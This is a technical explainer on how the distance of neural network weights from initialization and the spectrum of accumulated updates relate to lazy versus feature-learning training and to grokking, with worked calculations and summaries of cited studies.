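# Distance from initialization and the spectrum of accumulated weight updates as signals of transitions in neural network training

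## Accumulated updates and the two ways a network can train

A neural network's weights start at random values and move away from them during training. To measure how far they have moved, one can subtract the first saved copy of the weights (checkpoint) from each later one and track the size of the difference. If the difference grows slowly for thousands of steps and then rises sharply within a few hundred, that alone is not enough to tell whether the network has learned something new, because the difference reflects everything that has changed the weights, not just the task.

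### What moves the weights

Most of a network's weights are entries in matrices. A layer multiplies its input activations, a vector h, by its weight matrix W and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Before training, software fills W with random numbers, commonly Gaussian with variance 1/n for a layer with n inputs, which keeps activations at about the same size from layer to layer.

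Training repeats one small move many times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of examples, computes the gradient G of the loss (the measure of error) with respect to W, and steps against it:

W ← W − ηG

Here η is the learning rate, which most runs vary on a schedule. G depends on which batch is sampled, so every step contains some noise. Weight decay also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, regardless of the data.

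AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, combines weight decay with steps that adapt to each weight. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of the gradient's square:

W ← W − ηλW − η m/(√v + ε)

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign move by about η per step, even if that gradient is tiny. The decay term ηλW is outside the division, so all weights shrink at the same rate. The formula follows PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, where η defaults to 0.001 and λ to 0.01. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for training language models. Loshchilov and Hutter's original algorithm does not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, so a λ of 0.01 there removes 1% of each weight per step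 (before any schedule), compared with 0.001% under PyTorch's defaults.

### The accumulated update and its singular values

The accumulated update is the difference W_t − W_0 between a weight matrix at step t and the same matrix at the start of training. For example, if a 2-by-2 matrix starts with rows (0.7, −0.1) and (−0.5, 0.5) and has rows (1.0, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1.0) after training, the accumulated update has rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0.5).

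Its overall size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. The starting matrix has Frobenius norm 1, so the relative distance from initialization is also 0.71.

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of pieces σuvᵀ, where v is an input direction, u is the matching output direction, and the singular value σ is the factor by which the matrix stretches v. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. In the example, the singular values are about 0.67 and 0.22, and the first piece takes the input direction (0.71, 0.71) to the output direction (0.32, 0.95). The largest singular value is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, and here the first piece accounts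 for 90% of it.

An update with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) also has a Frobenius norm of 0.71, but its singular values are both 0.5, so no direction dominates. Both updates move the weights the same distance from initialization, so people also look at the spectrum to distinguish them.

### The lazy regime

Write θ for all the weights together, θ_0 for their starting values and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. Close to the start, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

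f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0)

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although it can still be a complicated function of x. Every smooth network stays close to this linear approximation for its first few training steps. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the network stays close to it until training stops. The gradients ∇f(x; θ_0) are then fixed features, and training only adjusts their coefficients.

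How does such a network learn? A gradient step on one example x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′; θ), and that changes the output on another input x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

This K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a correction to the network's output on one input changes its output on another. In general, K changes as the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in fully connected networks with suitably scaled weights, K converges to a fixed kernel as the layers become infinitely wide and stays constant throughout training. With squared error, the remaining error then splits along the eigenvectors of K, and each part shrinks exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue. A lazy network's loss can therefore fall a long way, but its kernel, and so the order in which it learns the parts of the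 task, is fixed at initialization.

Scaling a model's output can also produce this regime, even without large width. Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any smooth model h becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant α. For the scaled model αh to reach a target y, h needs to change by only y/α. When α is large, a weight change of order 1/α is enough, and the gradient of h hardly changes over so short a distance. The network therefore fits the data with its features almost unchanged.

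A model with one weight is enough to show the arithmetic (own example). The model is α(w² − 1). The weight starts at w = 1, where the output is zero, and the target output is 1.

| α | Weight that fits the target | Change in the weight | Change in the gradient of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 41% | 41% |
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Both settings fit the target exactly. Only the first has changed how the model responds to further training.

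For squared error Chizat and colleagues put this into a single number,

κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(w_0) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w_0)‖ / ‖Dh(w_0)‖²

where Dh is the first derivative of the model in its weights and D²h the second. The norm on the left is the initial error and the ratio compares curvature with slope. A κ far below 1 guarantees lazy training. A large κ does not rule it out. Over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and they stray from the path of the linear approximation by only order 1/α².

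Lazy training lowered test accuracy in 2019 experiments by the same researchers. They trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, once normally and once with α at ten million. Test accuracy for the VGG-11 network was 89.7% in normal training and 61.7% in lazy training. For a ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. The lazy networks also failed to fit their own training data, reaching only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on it, which the researchers attributed to badly conditioned linear approximations. Part of the gap in test accuracy therefore comes from slow optimization rather than from a lack of learned features.

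### The rich regime

In the rich regime, the internal features move. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a small experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows both regimes in one architecture. A network with 200 hidden neurons is trained to match a "teacher" network with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grow and cluster around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they barely move, though the loss still falls.

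Researchers still disagree about what counts as feature learning. Simon and colleagues write that everyone agrees on a minimum, which is that the hidden activations on a given example must change from their initial values. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) instead proposes a definition under which features evolve even in the lazy limit. This view has some merit, since Jacot and colleagues had already remarked that each hidden activation changes less as width grows while the collective change stays significant. The minimum definition has the advantage of being easy to check, by running the same inputs through two checkpoints and comparing the activations.

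In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) want the activations to change by an amount comparable to their own size, however wide the network, and show that this happens when the spectral norm of the update scales in proportion to that of the weights. This follows from the form of the gradient. For a single example, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of one output vector (the error signal) and one input vector (the activations h), so it has a single nonzero singular value and its input direction is exactly h. Learning steps therefore act on the activations with their full strength, while noise is mostly not aligned with them.

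The difference is large in a wide layer. Under the usual Gaussian initialization, a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has a Frobenius norm of about 32 and roughly preserves the length of the vectors it receives. An update of Frobenius norm 1 moves the weights by a relative distance of about 3%. If the update has a single direction that matches h, the layer's output shifts by about its own length. If the update is random noise of the same norm, the output shifts by about 3% of its length (all figures are own calculations). A small distance from initialization therefore does not prove that training is lazy.

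Real networks can fall between the lazy and rich regimes. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives a continuous scale of "richness", along which the change in the hidden activations grows as a power of the width. The boundary between the regimes is sharp only in the infinite-width limit and smooth at any finite width, so it is useful to measure how far a network has departed from its linear approximation. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) measures this directly by comparing the actual change in hidden activations with the change that the linear approximation predicts. The experiments used small residual networks trained with a recent optimizer named Scion, with 50 random seeds. The networks drifted toward the lazy regime as they got deeper under one method of scaling the layers with depth, but not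 under two others.

### Two readings of a jump

A network can also pass from one regime to the other within a single run. The best-known candidate is grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is perfect. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported it in small transformers that learned tables of modular arithmetic. In the best-known run, on division modulo 97, training accuracy was nearly perfect within a thousand steps, but accuracy on held-out examples took close to a million steps to reach that level.

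The sudden growth in the weight change may mark the moment of feature formation, when the gradient adds new task-relevant directions to the weights. It may instead come from optimizer drift, in which gradient noise, weight decay or the learning-rate schedule moves the weights without encoding anything about the task.

Weight decay alone can cause large drift, even in a network that has learned nothing. If the gradient is zero and AdamW runs at PyTorch's default settings, each step multiplies the weights by 0.99999. After 100,000 steps they have shrunk to 37% of their starting size, and the relative distance from initialization is 0.63 (own calculation). With the learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1 that Power and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the same shrinkage takes 1,000 steps.

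Recent work on grokking offers evidence for each reading. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) tracks the singular values of recent weight changes. The gap between the second and the third fell 15- to 110-fold in all 12 runs that grokked, and comparably in only one of 24 that did not, which looks like feature formation. However, every run that grokked had weight decay and 18 of the 24 controls did not, so only six controls can separate the effect of grokking from that of weight decay. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) supports the other reading. On two tasks, one with nested brackets and one with simple commands, the gap between the top two singular values of an attention matrix was still small when the network grokked. The gap kept growing long afterwards, which the paper attributes to continued weight decay.

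The two readings can also share a cause. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) show that weight decay prevents a perfect fit in a class of networks trained with squared error. The small remaining error is proportionally largest in the parts of the task that the current kernel represents worst. In their model, this error drives the growth of new features, so weight decay causes feature learning. The delay before generalization scales as 1/(ηλ), which is also the time that pure decay needs to shrink the weights to 37% of their starting size. Timing does not distinguish the two readings either, because linear models with fixed features can grok on the same timescale, as Pracher and colleagues note.

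Sometimes one run contains both drift and feature change. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained networks far past perfect training accuracy with Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, and without weight decay. The norm of the last layer grew rapidly, the loss spiked, the norm levelled off, and the cycle began again. They suspected that the curvature of the loss surface was the cause. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the growth to rounding. Once the network's score for the correct class exceeds the others by about 16, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's gradient to exactly zero but leaves the other gradients in place. This imbalance pushes the whole last layer in one direction, which is a form of drift. Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic makes the spikes disappear. Yet Thilak and colleagues found that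 the internal features changed quickly just as the growth gave way to a plateau, typically with a jump in validation accuracy. Dating the new features by the steepest growth of the last layer would therefore place them in the period when the features were changing least.

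## Measuring how far the weights have moved from initialization

The relative distance from initialization at step t is

RD(t) = ‖W_t − W_0‖ / ‖W_0‖

The bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. The result depends heavily on which weights W contains and which norm is used. In a wide layer, the same update can be a 3% change by the Frobenius norm and a 50% change by the spectral norm.

### Whole network or one layer at a time

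If W contains every weight in the network, the layers with the largest initial norms dominate the result. For example, a language model might have 24 hidden matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 entries and an embedding table that stores a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of 50,000 tokens (word pieces), with all entries starting at variance 1/1,024. If every hidden matrix moves by 50% of its initial norm and the embedding table does not change, the Frobenius distance for the whole network is 29% of its initial norm. If only the embedding table moves by 50%, the distance is 41% (own calculation).

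A large distance for the whole network can also wrongly suggest feature learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020) studied networks with one hidden layer in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* and measured the distance of the input weights only. The output of such a network is linear in its output weights, so they can change a great deal while the network stays in the lazy regime. The researchers proved that for some initial scales the input weights of a wide network hardly move. They noted that the output weights can meanwhile change so much that the relative distance of the whole network may grow without bound. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes similar phase diagrams for each layer of three-layer networks.

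Embeddings, biases and normalization gains (learned factors that rescale each activation) also behave differently from hidden matrices as networks get wider. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), Haas, Bordt and colleagues trained GPT-style language models of several widths with a learning rate proportional to 1/width. Updates to the hidden matrices had about the same effect on the activations at every width, but the effect of updates to the embeddings and gains shrank in proportion to 1/width. A wide model's embeddings can therefore look frozen while its hidden layers are learning.

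Biases usually start at zero, so their relative distance from initialization is undefined. Yang and colleagues treat a bias as a matrix with a single input, which makes the root-mean-square (RMS) change of its entries the natural measure. Gains usually start at 1, so their RMS change equals their relative distance.

### Why no fixed threshold separates lazy from rich

In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) mapped the boundary between the lazy and rich regimes by experiment and found that it depends on width. A fixed relative distance, such as 10%, therefore doesn't mark the boundary for all networks.

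Their predictor was α[f(x; w) − f(x; w_0)], which starts at zero and is scaled by α. Most of their networks had three fully connected hidden layers of width h and learned to sort Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothes, into two groups. The researchers varied the width, varied α over 11 orders of magnitude, and trained 10 to 20 networks from different random starts at each setting. They used gradient descent on all 10,000 training images with very small steps, and stopped once the network classified every image with a fixed margin. They used no random batches or weight decay, so the weights moved almost entirely because of the task.

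The regimes met at an α of about 1/√h. At that scale the NTK changed by about its own initial size. Above it the kernel changed little, and below it the kernel changed more. The relative distance of all the weights followed a different law on each side:

- Lazy regime: RD ∝ 1/(hα)
- Feature-learning regime: RD ∝ (√h·α)^(−b) / √h

The exponent b was about 0.23 in networks with five hidden layers and 0.35 in networks with two. A rough argument by the same researchers gives b = 1/(L + 1) for L hidden layers, which is 0.17 for five layers and 0.33 for two.

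The laws follow from counting powers of h. In this set-up, every weight starts with size about 1, and nearly all the weights connect hidden layers. The gradient moves each of these at a rate of about 1/(hα). Lazy training ends after a time that does not depend on h or α, so each weight moves by about 1/(hα), which gives the first law.

When α is far below 1/√h, the linear approximation fails at a time of about √h·α, before the network has fitted its data. By then each hidden weight has moved by only about 1/√h, but the activations have changed by an amount comparable to their own size, because the small weight changes feeding into a neuron add up instead of cancelling. The weights then keep growing in roughly the same direction until the output is large enough, and this growth contributes the factor with b.

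At the boundary both laws give a relative distance of about 1/√h, which is 10% at width 100 and 1% at width 10,000. A threshold that suits one width is wrong for another, and can even put two networks in the wrong order:

| Width h | √h·α | Regime | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | Lazy side | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | Feature learning | 2.9% |

The network that learns features has moved less (own calculation from the two laws, with b = 0.23 and constant factors left out). A wide network can therefore learn features even when its weights move little in Frobenius norm.

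Luo and colleagues faced the same difficulty and gave up on using a threshold. They argued that sharply distinct regimes exist only in the limit of infinite width, much as phase transitions in physics require infinitely many particles. They trained networks of 1,000 to 40,000 hidden neurons on four data points and plotted the final distance of the input weights from initialization against width on logarithmic axes. A falling line indicates the lazy regime, and a rising line indicates what they call the condensed regime, in which the active neurons gather along a few directions. The measured boundary between the regimes agreed with the one they derived, and a repeat on images of handwritten digits gave the same result. However, this approach requires training networks of several widths, because a single run gives only one point on the plot and the slope can't be measured from it.

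The loss function also affects which regime a network trains in, so two networks with identical initial weights can belong to different regimes. Haas and colleagues analysed networks trained by SGD with the usual random initialization and a single learning rate for all layers. With squared error, the learning rate has to fall at least as fast as 1/width to keep training stable, and feature learning then fades as the network gets wider. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, training stays stable when the learning rate falls only as 1/√width, and the hidden layers keep learning features at any width.

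Test accuracy also does not show which regime a network is in, because the better-performing regime depends on the architecture. Geiger and colleagues found that convolutional networks did better on CIFAR-10 when they learned features, in line with the earlier result of Chizat and colleagues, but that fully connected networks mostly did better in the lazy regime.

### The spectral condition

The distance laws of Geiger and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, which adds up all movement regardless of direction. The condition of Yang and colleagues uses the spectral norm, written ‖·‖₂ here. For a layer with fan-in inputs and fan-out outputs, they ask that

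‖W‖₂ ∝ √(fan-out/fan-in) and ‖ΔW‖₂ ∝ √(fan-out/fan-in)

where ΔW is the update and the constants of proportionality do not depend on width. If both hold in every layer, the features change by an amount comparable to their own size at every width.

The square root comes from the lengths of the activation vectors. If each activation is about 1 in size, the layer receives a vector of length about √fan-in and should output one of length about √fan-out. A matrix that stretches vectors by √(fan-out/fan-in) does this. The change in the output should also be about √fan-out long, so the update needs a spectral norm on the order of √(fan-out/fan-in).

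In general, ‖ΔW‖₂·‖h‖ is only an upper limit on the length of ΔWh, since the activations h may point away from the directions that ΔW stretches most. For a gradient step on one example, the length equals this limit, because the update is ΔW = −ηghᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the error signal, and h lies along the only direction that this matrix stretches.

A batch averages many such products, which could spread the update over many directions. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2023 on networks of width 300, using batches from CIFAR-10. They measured the update's stable rank, a smooth count of the directions a matrix uses, defined as the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. The stable rank stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, even for large batches, and the updates remained well aligned with the incoming activations.

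They then trained networks of widths 16 to 4,096 on 200 pictures of airplanes and cars, for 10,000 steps. One set used the maximal update parametrization (μP), a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width that satisfies the spectral condition. The other used the neural tangent parametrization, which leads to the lazy regime. For the middle layer they found:

| Change from start to end of training | μP | Neural tangent parametrization |
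|---|---|---|
| Relative change in activations | about constant | falls as 1/√width |
| Relative spectral distance | about constant | falls as 1/√width |

The relative Frobenius distance also fell with width under μP, although the features were changing just as much. The common claim that the weights of very wide networks do not move therefore depends on which norm is used. The fall agrees with the laws of Geiger and colleagues, which give a Frobenius distance proportional to 1/√h when √h·α is held fixed (the feature-learning case) and to 1/h when α is held fixed (the lazy case). These experiments also support using the spectral norm for accumulated updates, because the power laws held after thousands of steps, although the theory strictly covers only a few.

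The condition is sufficient for features to change, but not necessary. Yang and colleagues point out that the features of every layer can change even if only the first layer's weights move, because later layers pass the change on. *GQA-μP* (2026) also stresses that features can change when the condition fails, and proposes defining feature learning as the condition itself. A small spectral distance in one layer therefore does not prove that the layer's activations stayed the same.

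### A 1,024-by-1,024 example

The spectral norm of a Gaussian matrix is approximately the standard deviation of its entries times (√fan-in + √fan-out). For the earlier Gaussian layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, whose entries have variance 1/1,024 and whose Frobenius norm is 32, this gives (1/32)·(32 + 32) = 2.

A rank-one update has a single nonzero singular value. If that value is 1, the update's Frobenius and spectral norms are both 1. Adding it to the initial matrix is a change of 1/32, or about 3%, by the Frobenius norm and 1/2, or 50%, by the spectral norm. The percentages differ because the initial matrix's Frobenius norm is spread over hundreds of directions, while the update is confined to one.

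So small an update can have a large effect because its contributions to a neuron's input can add up, while those of the random initial weights mostly cancel. A typical initial weight is about 0.03 in size, and a typical entry of the update is about 0.001. Each output neuron adds up 1,024 products of a weight and an activation, with activations about 1 in size. The products from the initial weights have random signs, so their sum is about √1,024 × 0.03 ≈ 1. If the update's input direction matches the activations, its products all have the same sign for a given neuron, and their sum is about 1,024 × 0.001 ≈ 1, as large as the initial weights' contribution.

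The gap grows as the layer gets wider. The next table gives the relative distance for updates of Frobenius norm 1 to square layers with Gaussian initialization (own calculations).

| Width | Frobenius, any update | Spectral, rank-one update | Spectral, random update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 6.3% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 1,024 | 3.1% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 4,096 | 1.6% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 16,384 | 0.8% | 50% | 0.8% |

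The rank-one update and the random one have the same Frobenius norm, but the rank-one update's spectral norm is 8 times larger at width 256 and 64 times larger at width 16,384. Measured relative to the initial spectral norm of 2, the rank-one update's effect on the activations is still understated by half, because that initial norm describes the most stretched direction, while a typical vector keeps about its original length through the layer. This factor of two is the same at every width, so it doesn't affect comparisons across widths.

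### When the norm misstates the effect

A large spectral norm matters only if the activations point along the update's leading input direction. To check this, Haas and colleagues split the total change in a layer's output into two parts,

Δh = ΔW·x_t + W_0·Δx

where x_t is the layer's current input and Δx is how far that input has changed since the start. The first part is the effect of the layer's own update. The second is the change that earlier layers pass on. Simply comparing a layer's activations at two checkpoints mixes the two. In one test on small fully connected networks, the plain comparison gave the predicted dependence on width only above a width of about 4,000. The length of ΔW·x_t and the spectral norm of ΔW both gave it at a width of 64.

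The same researchers tracked the alignment ratio ‖ΔW·x_t‖ / (‖ΔW‖₂·‖x_t‖) while training transformers of different widths with AdamW. The ratio tended to fall during training but hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. The spectral norm is therefore a fair basis for comparing widths at a given step. It is a weaker basis for comparing early and late checkpoints, because the same norm may have less effect later. Haas and colleagues also found the norm less reliable for small networks trained with Adam, and they cite work showing that the condition fails for Mamba, an architecture that processes sequences without attention.

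The low-rank argument does not hold for every optimizer. Muon, a recent optimizer, replaces each update with a matrix whose singular values are all about equal. If all the singular values of a 1,024-by-1,024 update are 1, its Frobenius norm is 32. The relative distance is then 50% by the spectral norm, the same as for the rank-one update, but 100% by the Frobenius norm, compared with 3% for the rank-one update (own calculation). *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) notes that when the singular values are this close to equal, the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the rank approximates the spectral norm well. The same approximation would be very inaccurate for a low-rank update.

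According to *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), Muon also lengthens the weights faster than SGD does in layers whose output does not depend on the overall scale of their weights. In these layers the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so every SGD step makes them slightly longer, and their norm grows in the long run as the fourth root of the number of steps. Some of the distance from initialization in such a layer is therefore growth in length that does not affect the output.

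*Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) points out that μP guarantees the intended spectral norms across widths but not over a whole training run. So a spectral distance that rises with the number of steps is not by itself a sign of a transition.

### Which norm to report

For each hidden matrix, the relative spectral distance ‖W_t − W_0‖₂ / ‖W_0‖₂ is the better main measure, reported alongside the relative Frobenius distance. One can compute the spectral norm without a full singular value decomposition by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the accumulated update and then by its transpose, rescaling it each time, until the stretch factor converges.

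The spectral and Frobenius distances are more informative together than either is alone. If the spectral distance is far above the Frobenius distance, the movement is concentrated in a few directions. If the two are close, the movement is spread across directions about as evenly as the initial weights are, as it would be for pure noise. Weight decay acting alone gives exactly equal values because it only shrinks the initial matrix. A concentrated update can change activations without much total movement, though it may not encode anything about the task.

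Comparisons **across widths** should use the same layer, training step, loss and optimizer. A spectral distance that stays constant as width grows fits feature learning, while one that falls as 1/√width fits the lazy regime. A Frobenius distance that falls as 1/√width fits feature learning, while one that falls as 1/width fits the lazy regime.

**Comparing layers of different shape** by relative distance can mislead because their starting norms differ. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) defines a norm that accounts for shape, ‖W‖₂·√(fan-in/fan-out), which is the largest factor by which a layer can multiply the RMS size of its input. Many transformers have one matrix that expands 1,024 activations to 4,096 and another that reduces them back to 1,024. Suppose both start with Gaussian weights of variance 1/fan-in and receive an update of size 1 in this norm. The relative spectral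 distance is 67% for the first and 33% for the second, even though both updates can change their layer's output by the same RMS amount (own calculation). The shape-adjusted norm of the update, without division by the initial weights, is a fairer basis for comparison. Residual networks also need a correction for depth, because each block adds its output to a running total. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) extends the spectral condition to networks that grow in both width and depth.

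**Across parametrizations**, layers of the same shape can start at different sizes. A final layer with 1,024 inputs and one output has an initial norm of about 1 under the usual initialization and about 1/32 under μP. An update of norm 1/32 is a 3% change under the usual initialization and a 100% change under μP, but if it aligns with the activations, it shifts the output by about 1 in both cases (own calculation, leaving out constant factors). The norm of the update itself is therefore again the quantity to compare, and it is the only option for layers that start at zero, where relative change is undefined.

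For a single network, rather than a series of networks of different widths, the most direct measure is ‖ΔW·x_t‖ / ‖W_0·x_t‖, averaged over a fixed set of inputs. This ratio compares the size of what the weight change ΔW adds to the layer's output with the size of what the initial weights W_0 would produce from the same activations x_t.

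## Checking weight distance against changes in the kernel and the representation

Weight distance is only a proxy for feature learning. In the lazy regime the kernel stays fixed, so a more direct test is to compute the kernel at several checkpoints and see whether it changes. A changed kernel doesn't show that the new features are useful for the task, which requires labels or held-out data to check.

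### Computing the kernel on a sample of inputs

The NTK has an entry for every pair of inputs, so in practice one computes it on a fixed sample of n inputs. One backward pass per input gives the gradients, and their inner products form an n-by-n matrix K.

To compare K with its initial value K_0, researchers commonly use centered kernel alignment (CKA). After subtracting the mean from every row and column of two such matrices A and B, it is

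CKA(A, B) = Tr(AB) / (‖A‖·‖B‖)

with Frobenius norms. CKA is 1 if the two kernels are equal up to a constant factor and falls toward 0 as they become unrelated.

A similar formula measures how well a kernel suits a vector of labels y:

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖·‖y‖²)

For example, suppose two inputs have labels +1 and −1, and each has a kernel value of 1 with itself. The alignment is 0.95 if their kernel value with each other is −0.5, and 0.32 if it is +0.5 (own calculation). With +0.5, a gradient step that raises the output on the first input also raises the output on the second, which should fall.

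Storing the gradients used to compute the NTK can take a lot of memory. A ResNet-18 image classifier has about 11 million weights, so the gradients of 10 outputs on 1,000 images take up 440 gigabytes in 32-bit precision (own calculation). Working through one layer at a time, or tracking a single output, takes less memory. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) left the NTK out of its comparisons because of the computing resources it requires. It used the feature kernel of the last layer, whose entries are inner products of the activations that enter that layer. This kernel needs only forward passes, and the activations for the same 1,000 images take up about 2 megabytes. The feature kernel is the last layer's contribution to the NTK, so it does not measure changes in the gradients of earlier layers.

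### Grokking as a passage from lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that grokking happens when a network first fits its training data with its initial features and learns better ones only later. Their main example is a network with one hidden layer of N neurons,

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(w_i · x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

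The target is ½(β · x)², which depends only on the input's component along a hidden direction β. The researchers trained the input weights w_i with plain gradient descent and no weight decay.

The initial kernel is poorly suited to this task. With D input dimensions, its eigenvalues are about 1/D for linear functions and of order 1/D² for most quadratic ones. A model with fixed features therefore needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target, while a network that aligns its weights with β needs far fewer. With an amount of data between these two, the network can generalize only by learning features. In the experiments, the network first learned a function with a large linear component, which lowered the training loss but raised the test loss. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs (passes through the data), the weights began to align with β and the test loss fell.

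The output scale α controls how lazy training is. A larger α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. The constant ε controls how strongly the initial kernel represents quadratic functions, and so how well it aligns with the labels. A smaller ε also lengthened the delay, but it led to a lower final test loss because the network had to learn features to fit the data. The network never generalized with 50 training examples and grokked with 120, while with 500 its training and test losses fell together.

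The weight norm rose during training, both on this task and in a small network that grokked modular addition. Earlier explanations attributed grokking to weight decay and a falling norm, so these runs are counterexamples.

Kumar and colleagues also give a formula that helps interpret distance. Near the lazy limit, with squared error,

‖w − w_0‖² ≈ yᵀK_0⁻¹y

Suppose the initial kernel has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the label vector has length 1. The weights move a distance of 1 if the labels lie along the first eigenvector and 10 if they lie along the second (own calculation). Both networks use the same fixed features, so the longer distance reflects a harder task for the kernel. However, moving farther makes lazy training less likely to last, because the linear approximation becomes less reliable farther from the initial weights.

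Changing α alone also removed grokking on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW on modular addition. In the transformer, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. This fits the lazy-to-rich account, since weight decay keeps changing the kernel and a larger α limits that change. However, the transformer's loss diverged from that of its linear approximation early in training, and the transformer still grokked much later. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary.

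### Far from initialization with the same kernel

Weight decay can move a network's weights almost all the way to zero while the network still behaves like its initial kernel. This follows from *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023), which proves that the change from a kernel solution to a feature-learning one can be very sharp.

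They studied homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The initial weights are a fixed vector θ̄ times a large scale s, the initial output is zero, and the weight decay λ is small. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps. The change comes at a time of about (1/λ)·log s:

- **Before it**, the network classifies like the linear classifier that separates the training classes by the widest margin using the initial NTK features. With squared error, it computes the kernel regression solution.
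- **Soon after it**, the weights approach a solution that maximizes the margin using the full network or, with squared error, fits the data with the smallest weight norm. The proof shows that the solution meets the first-order conditions for an optimum, not that it is the best one.

As s grows, the period between the two becomes short compared with the time before it.

During the kernel phase, the weights are approximately s·e^(−λt)·θ̄, so they shrink but barely change direction. Their relative distance from initialization is about 1 − e^(−λt). With s = 100, this distance reaches 90% at half the time to the change and 98% at nine tenths of that time (own calculation). The kernel also shrinks, but by nearly the same factor in every entry, so its CKA with the initial kernel stays close to 1. The kernel comparison therefore correctly identifies this network as lazy, while the distance does not.

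Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97, using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped to 100% within ten million. At these settings, decay alone would shrink the weights to 37% of their starting size in five million steps (own calculation). Larger initial weights or weaker decay delayed the jump. Without decay, the network still generalized eventually, but not suddenly.

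The weight norm falls before the transition in this theory, but it rose in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. So we can't identify the transition by whether the norm rises or falls.

The same transition can also make a network worse. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task that suits the kernel solution, with a wide gap between the two classes. The network reached 100% test accuracy early but fell to nearly 50% much later. They call this "misgrokking".

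### The kernel can change long before test accuracy rises

In image classification experiments, *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* (Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues, 2024) found that the NTK departed from its initial state well before test accuracy improved. The networks had therefore left the lazy regime well before they generalized. If leaving it triggered generalization, the two should have happened at about the same time.

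Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds of points formed by each class's activations. This quantity did rise rapidly as the networks grokked, and it showed no such sharp rise in networks that generalized without delay.

Later work on other tasks found a more gradual change. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) used a related measure, the critical dimension. They estimated it by projecting the activations onto random subspaces and finding the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear classifier could still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower value means better-separated classes. They trained fully connected networks and transformers on modular addition, composing permutations and finding the parity of three hidden bits. Roughly 20–80% of the fall in critical dimension on training data, and 5–50%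 of the fall on test data, came before test accuracy began to rise.

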